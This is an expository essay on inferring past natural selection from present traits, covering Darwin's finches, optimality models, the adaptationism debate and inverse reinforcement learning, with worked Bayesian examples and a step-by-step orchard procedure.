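In 1988 the biologist Alan Grafen objected that Lande and Arnold's method detects selection in progress, whereas most biologists want to know why a trait exists. To learn what the spots on a butterfly's hindwing are for, he would paint spots on or remove them and see how the butterflies fared. Svensson replies that the two questions are more closely related than Grafen thought. If the present number of spots is the best one, selection must now be acting against butterflies with more or fewer, and Lande and Arnold's method can detect that. But both methods show only what the spots do today, which is evidence about the past only if the butterflies' surroundings were similar then.

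Grant did try to work back from present traits to past selection. The prediction of evolutionary change for several traits is:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the change in the traits' averages from one generation to the next, and G is like P but covers only the variation that offspring inherit. If Δz is instead the difference between two species, and G has stayed roughly the same, solving the equation for β gives the net selection needed to turn one species into the other. Schluter and Smith (1986) point out that one cannot infer past selection from an observed change without knowing these genetic quantities.

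By this estimate, about 20 droughts like the one in 1977 would turn the medium ground finch into the large ground finch, which would take about 2,000 years at one such drought a century. Turning it into the cactus finch would take about 13,000 years, because the cactus finch differs in its proportions as well as its size. Beak traits are genetically linked, so selection can easily enlarge all of them together but can't easily change one relative to the others.

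Grant admits that he ignored several complications, and later work on the island showed how serious they can be. His calculation gives only net selection, but selection often reversed direction. In *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, Grant and Grant found that selection on the size of the medium ground finch acted in both directions equally often. Two opposite episodes could cancel out and leave no visible change in the birds.

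A trait can also change with little selection. The cactus finch's beak became blunter during the 1990s, mostly because cactus finches interbred with medium ground finches. Someone with only the measurements from 1973 and 2001 would have inferred selection for blunt beaks.

Knowing that there was a drought also does not help much in working out which traits were selected, because the selection environment can include competitors as well as the weather. Medium ground finches with large beaks did better in the 1977 drought on Daphne Major but worse in the drought of 2004–05. By 2004 the large ground finch had settled on the island and competed with them for the large seeds.

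### Reverse engineering a trait

When biologists cannot watch selection, they often ask what problem a trait would solve well. An *optimality model* makes this question precise. The modeller lists the variants that could have arisen, works out from their benefits and drawbacks which would leave the most offspring, and compares that variant with the real one. If they match, selection for those benefits becomes a plausible explanation of the trait.

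Sober (1996), in *Evolution and Optimality*, stresses that an optimality model predicts only that the fittest *available* variant will evolve. Even that prediction can fail, because a small population may lose a good variant by chance, or the variant may not have had enough time to spread. Inheritance can also prevent the fittest variant from taking over. Suppose that the fastest zebras have one copy each of two versions of a gene. When two of them breed, on average only half of their foals inherit one of each, so the herd can never consist entirely of the fastest kind. Selection favours only speed in this case, but an observer who saw the lasting mixture of speeds might conclude that it favoured variety.

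Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked careless reverse engineering in a 1979 paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. A dome held up by rounded arches always has spandrels, the tapering spaces left between the arches. The mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of dividing organisms into separate traits and "proposing an adaptive story for each considered separately". They objected that if one story failed, another could always replace it.

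They also warned against treating a trait's present use as the reason it evolved. A sea turtle digs its nest with its forelimbs, but as Sober recounts, those limbs evolved long before turtles came ashore to nest. Insect wings seem to have first served to regulate temperature. Sober notes that selection may still have shaped the trait at each stage, so such cases are a reason for caution in inferring what was selected, but they don't show that selection is weak.

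Lande and Arnold presented their method as an answer to this criticism because it measures selection instead of relying on a story about it. It does so for traits that still vary in living populations. Where no such variation survives, an optimality model is still useful, but it needs to make a prediction that could turn out wrong. A modeller who adjusts the assumed drawbacks of each possible trait until the real one comes out best has learned nothing about the past.

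### Three kinds of adaptationism, or one

Gould and Lewontin called their target the adaptationist programme. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, argues that the dispute has lasted so long partly because "adaptationism" covers different views. *Empirical adaptationism* holds that selection is so powerful and widespread that most evolutionary outcomes can be predicted from it alone. *Explanatory adaptationism* holds that the apparent design of organisms is the great question of biology and that selection is the answer. *Methodological adaptationism* is advice to researchers to look for good design first.

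None of these implies another. Richard Dawkins, for example, can accept that most change in DNA is due to chance, and could still say that the part due to selection, even if it were only 1 per cent, produced eyes and wings. A researcher who doubts that most traits are optimal might still begin with an optimality model, because a gap between the model and the animal would show that something else had affected the trait.

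Only the empirical view is a straightforward claim about nature, and Sober and the biologist Steven Orzack proposed a test of it. For each of many traits, biologists would compare a model that includes only selection with one that also includes chance, migration and other factors. If the fuller model predicted hardly any better, selection would be enough to explain that trait. Godfrey-Smith suggests also comparing models of equal complexity, to see whether adding detail about selection improves a prediction more than adding information about other factors.

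Novick argues in *One Kind of Adaptationism* that all adaptationists are ultimately explanatory adaptationists. In one of her examples, taken from the philosopher Mingjun Zhang, a population is split into partly isolated groups and can reach a better form only through an intermediate one that does worse than its present form. Chance carries one group past the intermediate form, selection then improves that group, and migrants spread the better form to the others. A model that includes only selection correctly predicts the final result, just as it would if the better form had been available everywhere from the start. Anyone who calls selection a sufficient explanation must assume that the outcome matters more than how the population reached it. Novick holds that a view is adaptationist because it includes this kind of judgement about which questions are important. Without that judgement, only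 modest claims remain, which opponents of adaptationism could also accept.

The conclusion holds only if we reserve the word for views strong enough to rule out their rivals, and a biologist who uses optimality models merely as a first guess need not mind losing the label. The example matters more for inferring past selection from present traits, because it shows that a model can predict a trait perfectly and still give the wrong history for it. A model can also explain only why one available variant replaced another, so it may explain why fast zebras replaced slow ones but not why no zebra ever grew armour.

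### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an observer watches an agent and tries to infer the reward it is pursuing. In an early paper from 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no other action would have earned the agent more.

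Suppose an agent always chooses a nut over a berry. Its behaviour fits a reward of 1 for nuts and 0 for berries, but it also fits rewards of 100 and 99. Watching it choose nuts a thousand more times would not show how much it values berries.

An observer who can change the choices learns more. Suppose a nut is worth 1 to the agent, nothing is worth 0, and a berry is worth something in between. The observer offers a guaranteed berry or a 50 per cent chance of a nut. If the agent takes the berry, a berry must be worth at least 0.5. The next offer is then a guaranteed berry or a 75 per cent chance of a nut, and each answer again halves the range of possible values. After ten offers, the observer knows the value of a berry to within about 0.001.

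Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proved more generally in 2016 that an observer who can place an agent in any environment needs only a small number of experiments to recover its reward as completely as is possible in principle. Some ambiguity always remains, because doubling every reward never changes which choice is best.

These results assume that the agent chooses well. Without that assumption, an agent that takes the berry may want berries, or it may want nuts and be bad at getting them. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that an observer cannot decide between these explanations from behaviour alone, and argued that preferring the simplest one does not solve the problem. The observer also has to know something about how the agent makes mistakes.

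Even a correct answer describes only what the agent pursues, which may differ from what its training rewarded. If the method were applied to the CoinRun agents in levels where the coin had been moved, it would probably find a reward for going right, but it could not reveal that training had rewarded only the coin. A researcher would have to look at the training program to learn that, just as the Grants had to know which finches died.

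### One case where two hypotheses differ

The value of a well-chosen environment can be expressed in odds. Let A be the hypothesis that turtle hatchlings crawl towards the brightest direction, and B the hypothesis that they crawl towards the sea by some other sign. After each observation:

new odds of A = old odds of A × (probability of the act if A is true / probability of the act if B is true)

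Suppose hypotheses A and B start at even odds, and under either one a hatchling goes the wrong way 5 per cent of the time. On a dark beach, both predict a crawl to the sea. Each hatchling that does this multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, or 1, so even a thousand of them leave the odds unchanged. The original CoinRun levels were uninformative in the same way, because they suited two goals equally well.

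Then somebody puts a lamp inland, and one hatchling crawls towards it. The probability of this was 0.95 under hypothesis A and 0.05 under B, so seeing it multiplies the odds of A by 19 and raises the probability of A from 50 to 95 per cent. A second hatchling that does the same raises it to 99.7 per cent, if its behaviour is independent evidence. If both were following the same slope in the sand, the second would add little.

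The starting odds matter too. If A had started with a probability of only 1 per cent, the first hatchling would have raised it to about 16 per cent and the second to about 78 per cent. A less decisive test needs more observations. If an act has a probability of 0.95 under A and 0.6 under B, each occurrence multiplies the odds in favour of A by only about 1.6, and it takes seven in a row to move even odds past 19 to 1.

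The calculation compares only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of. If the hatchling had ignored the lamp and reached the sea, that would have been strong evidence against the brightness hypothesis, but the hatchling could have been following the slope of the beach or the sound of the waves. Testing with a lamp also shows only which rule hatchlings follow now. It doesn't show which rule selection favoured, and Fodor thought that question had no answer.

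### A procedure for an unfamiliar system

Suppose a woman inherits an orchard of an unnamed variety of apple. The fruit is small, thick-skinned and too sour to enjoy in October. The previous owner made new trees by grafting from the ones he liked best, and felled the others. She wants to know what he selected the apples for.

1. Find out what decided which variants stayed. The owner's diary of grafting and felling is better evidence than the words "finest dessert apple" on his crates. If he chose trees each March after tasting the last of the stored fruit, the score was probably how the apples tasted in March.

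2. Reconstruct the selection environment from something other than the trait, as palaeontologists did when they looked for fruit on the teeth of extinct animals. Slatted shelves in an unheated barn are independent evidence of winter storage, but a thick skin is not. It also helps to note what never varied. If every crop went into the same damp barn, nobody knows how the apples will keep in a dry kitchen.

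3. Look for the variants that lost. A neighbour may have grafts from some of the felled trees. She could then measure several traits in both groups and estimate how much each one mattered, remembering that an unmeasured trait may be responsible. If only the winners remain, she has no selection differential to start from.

4. Write down rival explanations before testing any of them. The thick skin may have stopped the fruit from drying out, or kept insects away. It may have come along with late ripening, which was what the owner wanted. Or it may be an accident of the one seedling from which all the trees descend.

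5. Choose a test on which the explanations disagree. Storing another crop in the barn would show only that the apples keep, which they all allow. If the skin helps by holding in water, thick-skinned apples should outlast thin-skinned ones even in a room without insects, and a coat of wax should help the thin-skinned ones to catch up. She should change one thing at a time, or she won't know which change made the difference.

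6. Keep the conclusion about the present apart from the conclusion about the past. The storage test shows what a thick skin does, and the diary shows what the owner rewarded. It takes both to support the claim that he selected for skins that preserve the fruit. If the diary is lost, that claim stays doubtful however clear the test is.

7. Stop when the remaining explanations agree about the decision at hand. The owner may have wanted sweet apples in March, or he may have been glad of any fruit by then. In either case, she should leave some of the crop in the barn until spring before she cuts down the trees.
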